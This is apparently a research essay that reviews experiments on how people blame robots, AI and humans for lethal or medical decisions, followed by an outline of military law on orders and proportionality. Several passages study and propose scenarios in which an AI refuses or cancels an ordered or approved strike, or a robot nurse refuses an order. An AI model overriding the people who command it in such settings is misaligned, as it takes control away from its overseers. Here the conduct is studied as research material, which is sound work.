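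In both the trolley and strike stories, an act endangers one person and saves more. People blame the robot in the trolley story about equally for acting and not acting, and the same is true of the machines in the strike story. Only the blame for the human reverses, with more for acting in the trolley story and more for not acting in the strike story. Because the strike story adds commanders who have approved the act, this reversal is perhaps the best indirect evidence for the command-structure explanation. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and the stories differ in other ways. The strike story also adds a war and terrorists, and it puts a child at risk, whereas the trolley would certainly kill its victim.

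### A stricter standard for machines

People may expect machines to get moral decisions right and judge them more severely when they get one wrong. Sundvall and colleagues set out to compare two actions, so that inaction could play no part. In their scenario, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and everyone falls into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard, acting without orders, has time to save either the two who caused the accident or the innocent fisherman.

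In the first experiment, 216 Finnish participants approved of the robot one point more, on a seven-point scale, when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the pair. For the human, the difference was 0.31 points, small enough to be chance. The robot's rating depended heavily on its choice and the human's hardly at all, much as in the hospital result, but this story contains no order that could have protected the human. A human nurse may therefore avoid blame for using force because people are generally more forgiving of humans in hard cases, and the doctor's order may have little effect.

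The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. Seven of the eight experiments had 3,752 participants in total, and the other was a web survey of around 19,000 people. The human-robot result in the first three experiments had *p*-values of .040, .042 and .038, all just below the usual threshold of .05. The web survey repeated the pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

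When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, the pattern reversed, and people judged the robot more harshly for saving the smaller number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm is most prominent in the story, and that the difference is largest for the worst available choice. One of their experiments, with 446 participants, does not fit this conclusion well. In it, the lifeguard chose between saving one guilty boater and one innocent fisherman. Participants strongly disapproved of saving the guilty man, which was clearly the worse choice, but they did not detectably disapprove more when a robot did it. Perhaps disapproval was already so strong that there was little room for a difference.

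A stricter standard for machines also fails to explain the results of the strike dilemma. Most participants thought the agent should launch, so under a stricter standard they should have blamed a machine for cancelling more than they blamed a pilot. Sundvall and colleagues report that they blamed the machine less.

A robot's appearance affects these judgments, but the direction varies between studies. Malle and colleagues found in 2016 that people judged a human-shaped robot much as they judged a human, but judged a mechanical-looking one differently. In a 2021 study by Laakasuo and colleagues, people thought worse of a robot's decisions if it had a human-like face. In the boat rescue, participants were harsher on an android that saved the guilty pair, whether or not the story gave it human-like intelligence, but were harsher on a flying drone only if the story called it intelligent. This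 last result is probably the most relevant to weapons, because a missile-carrying drone has no face. It suggests that people may judge a drone more harshly if it is described as able to think for itself.

### Reluctance to let machines decide

A simpler possibility is that people don't want machines making life-and-death decisions at all. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked participants whether it was appropriate for an agent to make a decision, whether that agent should be the one to make it, and whether someone should forbid the agent from making it. They combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning the agent was more acceptable as a decision-maker.

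The military case is another drone strike. A drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist in a crowded suburb, and either Colonel Jones or a computer, CompNet, decides to fire. The missile misses the terrorist and kills four children on their way to school. The colonel scored 2.97 and the computer 1.69. In a further experiment, the missile sometimes killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. Success made both decisions more acceptable, but the gap did not shrink detectably. Averaged over both outcomes, the colonel scored 3.53 and the computer 1.90.

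Bigman and Gray attribute much of the aversion to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker also found it less acceptable, but this correlation does not show which belief produced the other. A more direct test used a medical computer that described its emotions in an expressive voice. People credited it with somewhat more feeling than a computer with a flat voice but found it no more acceptable. Proven skill did increase acceptance of the computer, but only when participants compared it side by side with a doctor. When both succeeded in 75 percent of cases, 7 percent of participants chose the computer to decide about a child's surgery. When the computer's success rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it.

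In the military case, nobody gives the colonel or the computer an order, and both always fire. The results therefore concern who may decide whether to fire, and they don't show whether people would judge a computer more kindly for holding fire. Someone might think that no computer should have the authority to launch a missile and still think that this one, once given that authority, was right not to use it.

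An aversion to machines making decisions should lower approval of a machine whatever it chooses. In the nursing studies, participants rated the robot lower for using force but not for refusing, so aversion can't fully explain those results. It could still strongly affect how the public would receive an armed machine. Unlike Malle and colleagues, Bigman and Gray did not exclude people who refuse to see a machine as a moral agent, and these people are presumably among those who most dislike machines making such decisions.

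### Switching off life support

The 2025 end-of-life studies test both the stricter standard and the general aversion. Laakasuo and colleagues described a man who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake. In the scenario, set in 2051, either a human doctor or a robot doctor decides whether to switch off the ventilator keeping him alive.

Participants generally approved more of switching it off than of leaving it on. The 628 English-speaking participants rated the robot 0.76 points lower than the human for switching it off, and a Czech sample of 301 rated the robot 0.52 points lower. Ratings of the robot and the human for leaving it on did not differ significantly in either sample. If participants were equally averse to a machine making either choice, the ratings should have differed for both.

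The result is also a problem for the stricter standard, because the robot lost approval for making the *popular* choice. Laakasuo and colleagues note this when comparing their first results with the nursing studies, where the robot lost approval for the unpopular choice. They later suggest that the difference arises for the "worse" decision, but they grant that it is not always clear beforehand which decision that is. If researchers can identify the worse decision only from where the robot lost approval, the stricter standard cannot predict the result.

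Much as in the strike dilemma, people cared far less about which choice the robot made than about which choice the human made. Calculated the same way as for the nurses, the preference for switching off was about a ninth as strong for the robot as for the human in the English-speaking sample, and a little over a third as strong in the Czech one. The command structure is supposed to explain this pattern in the strike studies, but no commander or supervising doctor had told anyone to switch off the ventilator, so the pattern can arise without an order.

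In further experiments, with Finnish and English-speaking participants, one agent made a recommendation and another decided. Approval of switching off the ventilator fell as AI took over more of these roles. In the Finnish sample, it was 0.81 points lower for an all-machine team than for an all-human one. Human doctors also received less approval for switching it off when they acted on a machine's advice. When the decision was to leave the ventilator on, approval did not depend on who was on the team.

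Laakasuo and colleagues suspect that people are especially sensitive to machines that override a person's autonomy. This explains the forced medication case better than the case of Andy, who is unconscious and whose wishes the story does not give. To test the idea, they told 830 participants about a conscious, dying patient who asks for help. When the doctor withdrew a respirator at the patient's request, the robot's disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. But the robot still scored significantly lower for withholding treatment, giving dangerous pain relief and ending the patient's life with drugs, even though the patient had asked in every case. The abstract's claim that the difference disappears in active euthanasia is therefore too strong.

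An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that if people trust a robot's judgment less, they should want it to leave the ventilator on, because switching it off can't be undone. In support of this, the robot's disadvantage for switching off was small and not significant when participants read that both doctors were highly competent. Unexpectedly, however, the competent robot scored lower than the competent human for leaving the ventilator on. In the hospital, competence did not remove the robot's penalty for using force, so distrust of its skill can't be the only reason for that penalty.

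### Comparing the settings

The table sets these results beside the strike studies.

| Setting | Was there an order? | Choice people preferred | Human-machine difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | Commanders had approved the launch | Launching | More blame for the pilot if she cancels than if she launches; about equal blame for the machines either way |
| Forced medication | Yes, to use force | Refusing, mainly for the robot | Less approval of the robot for obeying; little difference for refusing |
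| Runaway trolley | No | Doing nothing for a human, acting for a robot | Harsher judgment of the robot for doing nothing |
| Boat rescue | No | Saving the innocent man, mainly for the robot | Less approval of the robot for saving the guilty pair |
| Life support, patient in a coma | No, but sometimes a recommendation | Switching it off, mainly for a human | Less approval of the robot for switching it off |
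| Failed drone strike | No | Not measured | Computer less acceptable than the colonel as decision-maker |

No single explanation covers all the settings. The command structure can account for the missile strike and the forced medication, and it explains better than any alternative why human ratings reverse between the trolley and the strike. But human-machine differences also appear where nobody has given an order, so there must be at least one other cause. A stricter standard is consistent with the results for the boat rescue and the hospital, but not for the missile strike or the ventilator. Laakasuo and colleagues report that none of their own hypotheses held up consistently, and they say the field cannot yet predict which decisions will produce a difference.

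The reviewer's idea about playing safe may explain more than the ventilator result. Firing a missile, forcing medication on a patient and switching off life support are all drastic acts, and in all three cases people judge the machine more favorably, relative to the human, when it holds back. The trolley is the exception, perhaps because holding back there means watching five people die. But cancelling the strike lets a bombing go ahead, so that can't fully explain the difference. Testing the idea would require an experiment in which the same act is reversible in one version and irreversible in another.

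The studies' age is another reason for caution. Laakasuo and colleagues designed the nursing experiments in 2015, Sundvall and colleagues began collecting data in 2017, and Bigman and Gray published in 2018. Participants then had little experience of capable AI, so they had to imagine the robot nurse or lifeguard, probably with help from films. People who now use AI at work might trust a machine's judgment more, or might have seen enough of its errors to trust it less. Laakasuo and colleagues still found a difference in the end-of-life paper they submitted in 2024, but participants again had to imagine a machine decades in the future.

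For an order that most people would condemn, such as an order to fire on a farmhouse with only a civilian inside, the surviving explanations all give reason to expect harsher judgment of an obedient machine than of an obedient human. Orders don't excuse a machine as they can a soldier, people may apply the norm it breaks more strictly to machines, and its action is drastic and irreversible. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect extra blame for a machine that refuses. The hospital results show this pattern for an order to medicate someone by force, but whether it would hold for an order to kill is still a guess.

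## How blame and felt responsibility are shared with a machine

The experiments described so far mostly asked people to judge a single agent, so a participant who objected to what the drone did could blame only the drone or nobody. Real attacks involve more people. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, engineers trained the recognition software and operators sent the drone towards a petrol station.

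Researchers who ask about several parties usually have participants rate each one separately. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant can hold everybody fully responsible, or nobody. If the public saw a responsibility gap, every rating would be low.

### A war crime that nobody ordered

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) looked for this responsibility gap using a story adapted from his work. General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. In one version the pilot is Woods, an experienced human. In the other it is EMEX2, an AI that can make its own decisions.

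The analysis covered 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany), each of whom read one randomly assigned version. On seven-point scales, they rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the human or the AI pilot did it. But they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives both differences in standard deviations.

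| Difference in moral responsibility | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot above AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General who sent the AI above general who sent the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These effects are large compared with those in the strike studies. The average of the pilot's and general's ratings was above the midpoint of the scale in both versions and did not differ significantly between them, so people do not seem to see a responsibility gap here. Part of the responsibility that Woods would have carried apparently shifts to the general, and much of the rest stays with EMEX2. EMEX2's average rating was above the midpoint, although in Japan this difference could be due to chance.

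Kneer and Christen's ratings show that people judge a general more harshly when he works with a machine than when he works with a human pilot. This contradicts their discussion, which says that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command when they work with a machine. But a general who sends an AI is still held less responsible than a human pilot who drops the bomb himself. If an army replaced its pilots with machines, no human would therefore be blamed quite as much for an atrocity as the pilot used to be.

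They also cite a 2022 finding by Feier and colleagues that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a human, and call it consistent with their results. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison between the two generals, which points the other way. Perhaps people hold a superior responsible for a machine's act but still hesitate to punish him for it.

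The evidence for an unchanged total is weaker than the evidence for the other results. Germans lowered the pilot's rating by much more than they raised the general's, at least when measured in standard deviations, and in one of the three countries the difference in the totals came fairly close to significance (*p* of about .08). Participants also could not rate the programmers. If they would have blamed the makers of EMEX2, the total for everyone involved may be higher when a machine drops the bomb.

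The general in the story ordered an attack on a factory, so the pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers goes beyond his orders and can't use them as an excuse. The story therefore doesn't test obedience or refusal, but the results are still relevant to the prediction that people will judge an obedient machine more harshly than an obedient human. That prediction was based partly on the idea that people might hold machines to a stricter standard, or might dislike machines doing anything drastic. Bombing surrendering soldiers is as drastic as anything in the earlier experiments, but people held the machine less responsible.

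Two differences in design may explain this. Participants in the strike and nursing studies rated only one agent and could not blame anyone else, whereas participants here could expect a question about the general. Kneer and Christen also included people who refuse to see a machine as a moral agent, whom Malle and colleagues excluded. Including them would lower the average blame given to the AI.

### More autonomy for the machine

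Making an existing machine more capable, like replacing a pilot with an AI, changes the machine's part in a killing. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, varied a machine's capability in an experiment with 282 participants. They described an armed robot that walks on two legs. For half of the participants, it had advanced sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and less human oversight, and for the other half it was more basic.

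All participants then read about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer orders a technical operator to deploy the robot, which fires its machine gun in circumstances that are "not fully clear". The soldiers find two dead men and a wounded girl, who later dies. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much blame each party deserved for what happened to the girl.

| Blame for the girl's death | Basic robot | Sophisticated robot |
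|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the sophisticated robot more than the less sophisticated one (*d* = 0.33), but still much less than either human. Blame for the officer and the operator did not change detectably. Taken at face value, the robot's extra blame adds to the humans' blame, so a military would not reduce the blame its officers receive by buying a more sophisticated robot.

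The evidence for the operator is weaker than for the officer. The operator's blame fell by 0.17 points, but each group had only about 140 people, and the standard deviations were about 1.6. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of 0.55 to a rise of 0.21. A fall of half a point would be nearly as large as the robot's gain of 0.58, so it remains possible that the operator lost roughly as much blame as the robot gained.

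Participants who blamed the officer more also tended to blame the operator more (*r* = .63), as if they saw the two as a team. Blame for the robot was only weakly related to blame for the officer (*r* = −.16) and unrelated to blame for the operator (*r* = .003). If individual participants had been shifting a fixed amount of blame from human to machine, the last two correlations should have been strongly negative.

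Two other experiments in the same paper give a more precise result, although they aren't military. Each participant read descriptions of eight accidents, such as a worker at a car plant being impaled by a metal rod. The descriptions were identical except that they called the cause either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine". Calling it an autonomous robot raised the blame it received by 0.29 points in one experiment (145 participants) and 0.35 in the other (143). The first experiment also asked about the manager responsible for safety, whose blame changed by 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, so a large shift of blame away from the manager is unlikely.

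Other research has found that blame shifts away from the human. Kneer and Stuart report an experiment in which more blame moved from the human user to the AI when the AI was more computationally sophisticated. Dawtry and Callan review studies of self-driving cars, most of which find that as the car takes over, people blame the person in the driver's seat less and the manufacturer more. *Hazardous machinery* includes no ratings of a manufacturer, so it may have missed the party whose share of the blame grows most.

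The humans in these studies also had different jobs. A driver who lets the car steer has handed over his own task and can say he wasn't driving. An officer who sends a robot into a compound still makes the decision to deploy it, however autonomous the robot is. On this reading, a machine's autonomy excuses the person whose work it takes over, while everyone above that person remains about as open to blame as before. This fits the case of the general in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* fairly well, but no experiment has tested it directly.

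People seem to blame a machine more when they see more of a mind in it. Dawtry and Callan found that participants who credited the armed robot with more planning and self-control blamed it more (*r* = .39), and *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports much the same result for non-military wrongs, including an AI that showed violent videos to children. Perceived emotion matters less, because participants saw almost none in either robots or ordinary machines but still blamed the robots more. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, 746 people judged a human driver and an AI driving assistant, and assigned some responsibility even to the assistant.

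### Whether blame for the machine spares its makers

One worry about blaming machines is that companies and armies will use them to avoid blame. If the public is satisfied once it has blamed the drone, the firm that trained the drone badly may not be held responsible. This worry depends on whether a person who blames the machine then blames the humans less, which averages for whole groups can't show.

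*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) has the most detailed evidence, from three experiments with 1,153 participants. In the first, an AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, an AI in a hospital emergency room wrongly decides that Taylor's case isn't urgent, and Taylor either gets medication after a long wait or dies. Participants rated blame for the AI, its developer and its user (the firm or the hospital) from 0 to 6, and explained their ratings in their own words.

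The researchers sorted 993 of these explanations into categories that could overlap, and compared the ratings of people who gave each kind of explanation with the ratings of those who didn't:

| Reason given for the AI's rating | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the decision, or is to blame (417 people) | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| A machine can't be to blame (174) | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
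| The AI acted as people programmed it (443) | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| Someone should have overseen it (194) | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

People who pointed to the machine's own role blamed the developer slightly more and the hospital or firm no less, so they did not use the AI as a scapegoat. Lima and colleagues suggest that some people may treat an AI and its developer as nearly the same thing, or hold the developer liable much as an employer is liable for staff.

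In the table's third row, people who thought the AI had only followed its programming blamed the AI one point less and the developer half a point more. The first row shows no such trade-off. Both attitudes were common. Blame would look shared in a sample where most people held the first row's attitude, and transferred to the developer where most held the third row's, which might explain some of the disagreement between studies.

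These are correlations, and people were giving reasons for their rating of the AI, so those reasons unsurprisingly predict that rating well. They predict ratings of the developer and user much less well. A general tendency to blame would also make people harsh on both the AI and its developer, though it should have made them harsher on the user too.

The parts of the stories that the researchers varied are better evidence about causes. When the AI explained its decision by Taylor's sex or race, participants blamed the developer considerably more but the AI hardly any more. When Taylor died, blame rose the most for the hospital. People seem to blame each human party for what it could control, the developer for the system's reasoning and the hospital for the consequences of using it. If this carries over to weapons, the public would blame a manufacturer for a drone that mistakes prams for ammunition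 boxes, and blame an army more for the number of dead.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants. In stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, a human and a machine acted independently and contributed to the same harm. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so. In the third study, blaming one agent reduced the blame participants gave the other.

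This needn't contradict Lima and colleagues, because the soldier, the manufacturer and the commander are each related to the machine differently. The machine's mistake may clear a soldier who fights beside it, just as one driver running a red light is a reason to excuse the other driver in a collision. The same mistake gives people a reason to look more closely at the company that made the machine, just as a car's brake failure is evidence of a fault at the factory. A commander is somewhere in between, since he neither built the machine nor worked alongside it, but he did decide that it was fit to send.

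### A human who could have stepped in

Governments often promise to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that the machine can't act until a person authorises it. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" has no control once the system is running. Much of the regulatory debate is about whether a weapon needs a person in the loop or on the loop.

People who assign blame don't seem to care whether a human operator is in the loop or on it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 260 participants read about a hospital AI that misclassifies a patient, who then dies. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. Ratings for all four were much the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. Taking her out of the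 loop changed her rating by at least 1.39 standard deviations and the ratings of the IT staff and the board by at least 0.73. The AI's rating did not change across the three versions.

The nurse's position affected how people divided responsibility among the humans, but barely changed how much they assigned to the machine. With fewer than 90 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between having the nurse in the loop and on the loop, but a second experiment with 520 people showed the same general pattern.

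That second experiment also varied whether the system met two conditions that some philosophers set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands what it can and can't do. When the system failed these conditions, ratings changed for the IT staff and the board but not for the nurse. According to the abstract, design failures move blame up the decision-making chain without relieving the person nearest the harm.

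A military operator with an abort button can refuse a strike. If the public treats her like the hospital nurse, it will hold her responsible because she had the button, even if the machine had design flaws she couldn't have known about. An experiment could examine this more precisely by varying how many seconds she has to press it. If no one could press it in time, the button might do more to protect the manufacturer from blame than to protect civilians from harm.

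None of these studies varies an order, and none includes a machine that refuses one:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Whom participants rated |
|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Christen | Human or AI pilot | Pilot, general |
| Dawtry and Callan | How sophisticated the robot was and how much oversight it had, or whether it was called a robot | Machine, officer and operator, or a manager |
| Lima and colleagues | The AI's explanation, the harm, and what people read about its autonomy | AI, developer, user |
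| Meier and colleagues | Which agent broke a norm | Human, machine |
| *In the loop, out of sync* | The operator's power to intervene, and the quality of control | AI, nurse, IT staff, board |

The hospital experiment comes closest to testing refusal, because it varies whether the nurse *could* have stopped the machine. In the raid story, an officer gives an order in every version, but only to deploy the robot.

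Researchers could easily add the missing questions to the strike dilemma. If the AI cancels the approved strike and the bombers go on to kill dozens of people, participants could rate how much blame the AI, the commanders, the operator and the developer each deserve. The developer could not claim that the machine was following orders, and people who think an AI only does what its programmers made it do would presumably blame the programmers for the bombing. If the AI launches and the child dies, the developer can point to the commanders' approval. A developer that expects to be blamed more for a cancelled strike has a commercial reason to build a machine that launches. The experiment would show whether the public gives developers this incentive.

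Even a perfect version of the study would measure opinion. A military court hears a defence and decides each defendant's guilt separately, so an officer's average rating of 5.02 out of 7 is weak evidence of whether he would be convicted. The ratings are more useful for predicting whom the press and parliament will blame.

### Cadets and soldiers who share the decision

How responsible people *feel* is separate from how responsible others think they are, and it probably has more effect on what happens before anyone dies. Someone who feels that the machine is really deciding may check the target less carefully. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a split among military ethicists over tools that detect and classify objects. Optimists expect these tools to reduce mistakes and civilian deaths, while pessimists fear they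 will open a responsibility gap and weaken the average soldier's moral self-restraint.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports an experiment relevant to the pessimists' fear. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked sometimes without AI support, sometimes with an aggressive AI and sometimes with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations.

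The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They measured it explicitly, by asking about responsibility, and implicitly. A common implicit measure is how long people think passed between an action and its result. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily, and they can't easily adjust their answer to look good.

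The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI than when they worked without one. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in morally difficult situations than in easy ones. These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A cadet can feel strongly that he is the one attacking and still say afterwards that the system shares the responsibility.

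The conservative AI also lowered the responsibility cadets reported, so apparently any adviser can have this effect. If cadets had only been looking for someone to share the guilt of an attack, only the aggressive AI should have lowered it. An AI that recommends holding fire may make it easier for an operator to refuse an order, since she can say that the system recommended the same thing, but it may also leave her feeling that the refusal wasn't quite her own decision. This would help a pilot who has been told to bomb a farmhouse with only a civilian inside, but it would be bad if she cancelled a justified strike without thinking.

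Operators who report feeling less responsible aren't necessarily mistaken. If an adviser, human or machine, influences a decision, it is fairly reasonable to think the decision was partly the adviser's. The danger is that other people may not share the operator's view. The nurse in the hospital story remained answerable as long as she could intervene, and the operator in the raid story received almost as much blame as the commanding officer. An operator who relaxes because an AI is helping could face more blame at an inquiry than they expected.

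Telling whether the machine itself mattered requires a comparison with a human adviser. Tossell, Kuenne and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US cadets over three months while a robot or a human advised them on moral decisions. They conclude that robot advisers can influence nuanced moral decisions, and that this influence contributes to later judgments. But they warn designers not to assume that isolated prompts from an AI will permanently change people's moral priorities. They recommend showing people the trade-offs and competing values together, and relying on human reflection for the rest.

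The experiment lasted three months, while most of the other studies here took one online session. But its sample is small. If the cadets were split evenly, with 31 in each group, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it might well miss a moderate difference in persuasiveness between a robot and a human, in either direction. The key difference between advice and an order here is also that a cadet who ignores advice hasn't disobeyed anybody.

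The Australian Army has used choice modelling, a method from economics, to study how software that recognises objects in images affects soldiers' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* treats over-reliance and "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, as the main ethical risks. In a choice experiment, people face a series of situations that differ in several respects at once, and the researchers work out how much weight each respect carries. A typical model for a decision to fire is

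$$P(\text{fire}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2)}}$$

where *x*₁ might be the number of civilians nearby and *x*₂ whether the AI has labelled the target as hostile. If *b*₂ is large compared with *b*₁, the label can outweigh several civilians. This is a more precise measure of reliance than asking soldiers whether they trust the software, since they may not know. It can't show by itself whether they feel less responsible when they follow the label, and so it helps that the Australian participants also answered open questions straight after making their choices.

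All of these participants knew that nobody would die, and they had no commander who would remember what they did. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Cadets may follow an AI more readily in a game because nothing depends on it, but a real operator who is tired, frightened and short of time may follow it even more readily. The comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than the absolute levels. An AI's recommendations will probably influence real operators too, but the number of extra strikes an aggressive system would cause can't be estimated from a simulation.

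A simulation could put a cadet and an AI in the same chain of command. A commander orders a strike, the AI refuses to carry it out, and the cadet has to decide whether to fire manually. Cadets who fire might feel more responsible than cadets who never had an AI, because they acted against a warning. Or they might feel less responsible, because a commander gave the order and the AI's refusal seemed like a malfunction.

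## What law and moral philosophy say about orders and blame

A commander's order often doesn't legally excuse a cadet who fires by hand after an AI has refused, though he may feel that it does. Soldiers can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one, and a pilot in the strike dilemma would probably have only minutes to work out which kind she had received.

### What a pilot owes her commanders

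Armed forces require their members to obey lawful orders and punish those who don't. American military law presumes that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, so a soldier who disobeys risks a court later finding the order valid. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the American military's rules for criminal trials, excludes conscience, religion and personal philosophy as excuses for disobeying an otherwise lawful order. A pilot who is ordered to fire and cancels a lawful strike therefore can't defend herself by saying she couldn't bring herself to endanger a child.

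An unlawful order creates no duty to obey, and obeying it can be a crime. After the Second World War, the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal ruled out superior orders as a defence and let judges consider them only when setting the sentence. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV, under which acting on orders does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The proviso protects a soldier whose officer will shoot him if he doesn't fire, but it would hardly protect a drone pilot who would risk her career by refusing.

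The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Under Article 33, an order relieves a person of criminal responsibility if three conditions all hold:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the order.
2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mostly for war crimes.

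Under the first condition, the pilot in the strike dilemma can't use the defence if her commanders only gave her permission to fire, because she had no obligation to do so. The story is vague about how much discretion she had, which makes the blame ratings hard to interpret. In court, the amount of discretion she had would help decide whether she could use the defence.

Lawyers would also call Article 33 an excuse rather than a justification, because the killing remains a crime and the commander who ordered it remains guilty. The order excuses only a subordinate who had to obey and could not reasonably have known it was unlawful. A court therefore has to establish what a pilot knew, while participants in an experiment can blame her less because of the order without considering her knowledge.

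The best-known convictions show that the illegality is usually plain. In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers who had helped to fire on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. In 1956 Israeli border police shot nearly fifty villagers at Kafr Qasim who were returning home unaware that a curfew had begun. The court that convicted the policemen wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it. Lieutenant William Calley claimed that he had orders to kill the villagers of My Lai in Vietnam. An American military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973 because a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that such an order was unlawful. In all three cases the victims were helpless, and the men who shot them could see that it was wrong without weighing competing considerations.

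The table gives a simplified version of a subordinate's position.

| Order | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | She can face punishment for disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | She may have an excuse under Article 33 | No offence, if the court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | She has no excuse | No offence, since the law required her to refuse |

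In the middle row, refusing is riskier than obeying. A pilot who obeys an order she doubts may have an excuse even if her doubts were sound, but she has no protection if she refuses and her doubts were mistaken. This gives a cautious subordinate a reason to fire. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed the pilot more for cancelling, which adds social pressure in the same direction.

### Whether the strike is lawful

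Under the rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rule. Proportionality depends on the expected harm and advantage, so a strike can be lawful even if the child dies and the terrorists turn out to have no explosives, or unlawful even if everyone in the street survives.

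The treaty does not specify how much military advantage justifies the loss of a civilian life. Killing several fighters who are about to attack is a substantial and immediate advantage, and the harm is a risk to one child. Most military lawyers would probably approve the strike on those facts. They might disagree about how to count the bombers' intended victims, because saving civilians from an attack is not obviously a *military* advantage. If those victims are not counted, the case for the strike is much weaker.

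Excessive harm would not by itself make the pilot a criminal either. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be *clearly* excessive, so a strike might break the rule of proportionality without being a crime the International Criminal Court can try. Even if the strike was a crime, the pilot might have an excuse under Article 33, because disproportionate harm is seldom obvious enough to make an order manifestly unlawful.

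The duty to take precautions probably matters more here. People who plan an attack must do what is feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by choosing a smaller warhead or a different time. The protocol also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive. A child who walks into the blast zone after commanders approved a strike is a clear reason to reassess it. Their approval doesn't settle whether the strike is still lawful if they gave it without knowing about her.

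The strike dilemma in the experiments offers only two options, launching or cancelling. This makes the moral choice clearer, but it removes the question a military lawyer would probably ask first, which is whether the pilot had another feasible option. A real pilot would usually look for one, such as waiting two minutes, warning the commanders or aiming at the far side of the compound. If waiting was feasible and she fired anyway, she may have broken the law, however important the target was.

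All of this assumes an armed conflict. But *Eye in the Sky* is set in Nairobi, and Kenya is not a battlefield. Outside armed conflict, human rights law generally permits lethal force only where it is strictly necessary to protect life, and accepting a bystander's death is much harder to defend. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. The child in the film's blast zone is in a rather similar position.

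So the law may permit the strike, and may require it if the commanders ordered it. Moral views vary more. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than failing to prevent killing may conclude that the pilot must refuse, while a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, may conclude that she must fire. A pilot who refuses on moral grounds might well be right and still be convicted at her court martial.

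### Replacing the pilot with a machine

None of these duties applies to a drone. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, and most crimes in its statute require intent and knowledge. A state could write the rule of proportionality into a drone's software, but the state's people would then be using the software to meet their own obligations.

That leaves four candidates:

- **The operator** is liable in the ordinary way if she sends the machine against civilians, or knows that it can't tell civilians from soldiers and uses it in a crowded street. If she reasonably expected a lawful attack, she lacks the intent that most war crimes require.
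- **The commander** is liable for ordering a crime, and sometimes for failing to prevent one.
- **The developer** is usually far from any particular attack. To be guilty of a war crime as an accomplice under the Rome Statute, a person must generally help for the purpose of making the crime easier. Victims could try to sue for a defective product, but American courts protect military contractors who built what the government specified and warned it of the dangers they knew about.
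- **The state** is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. It can't go to prison.

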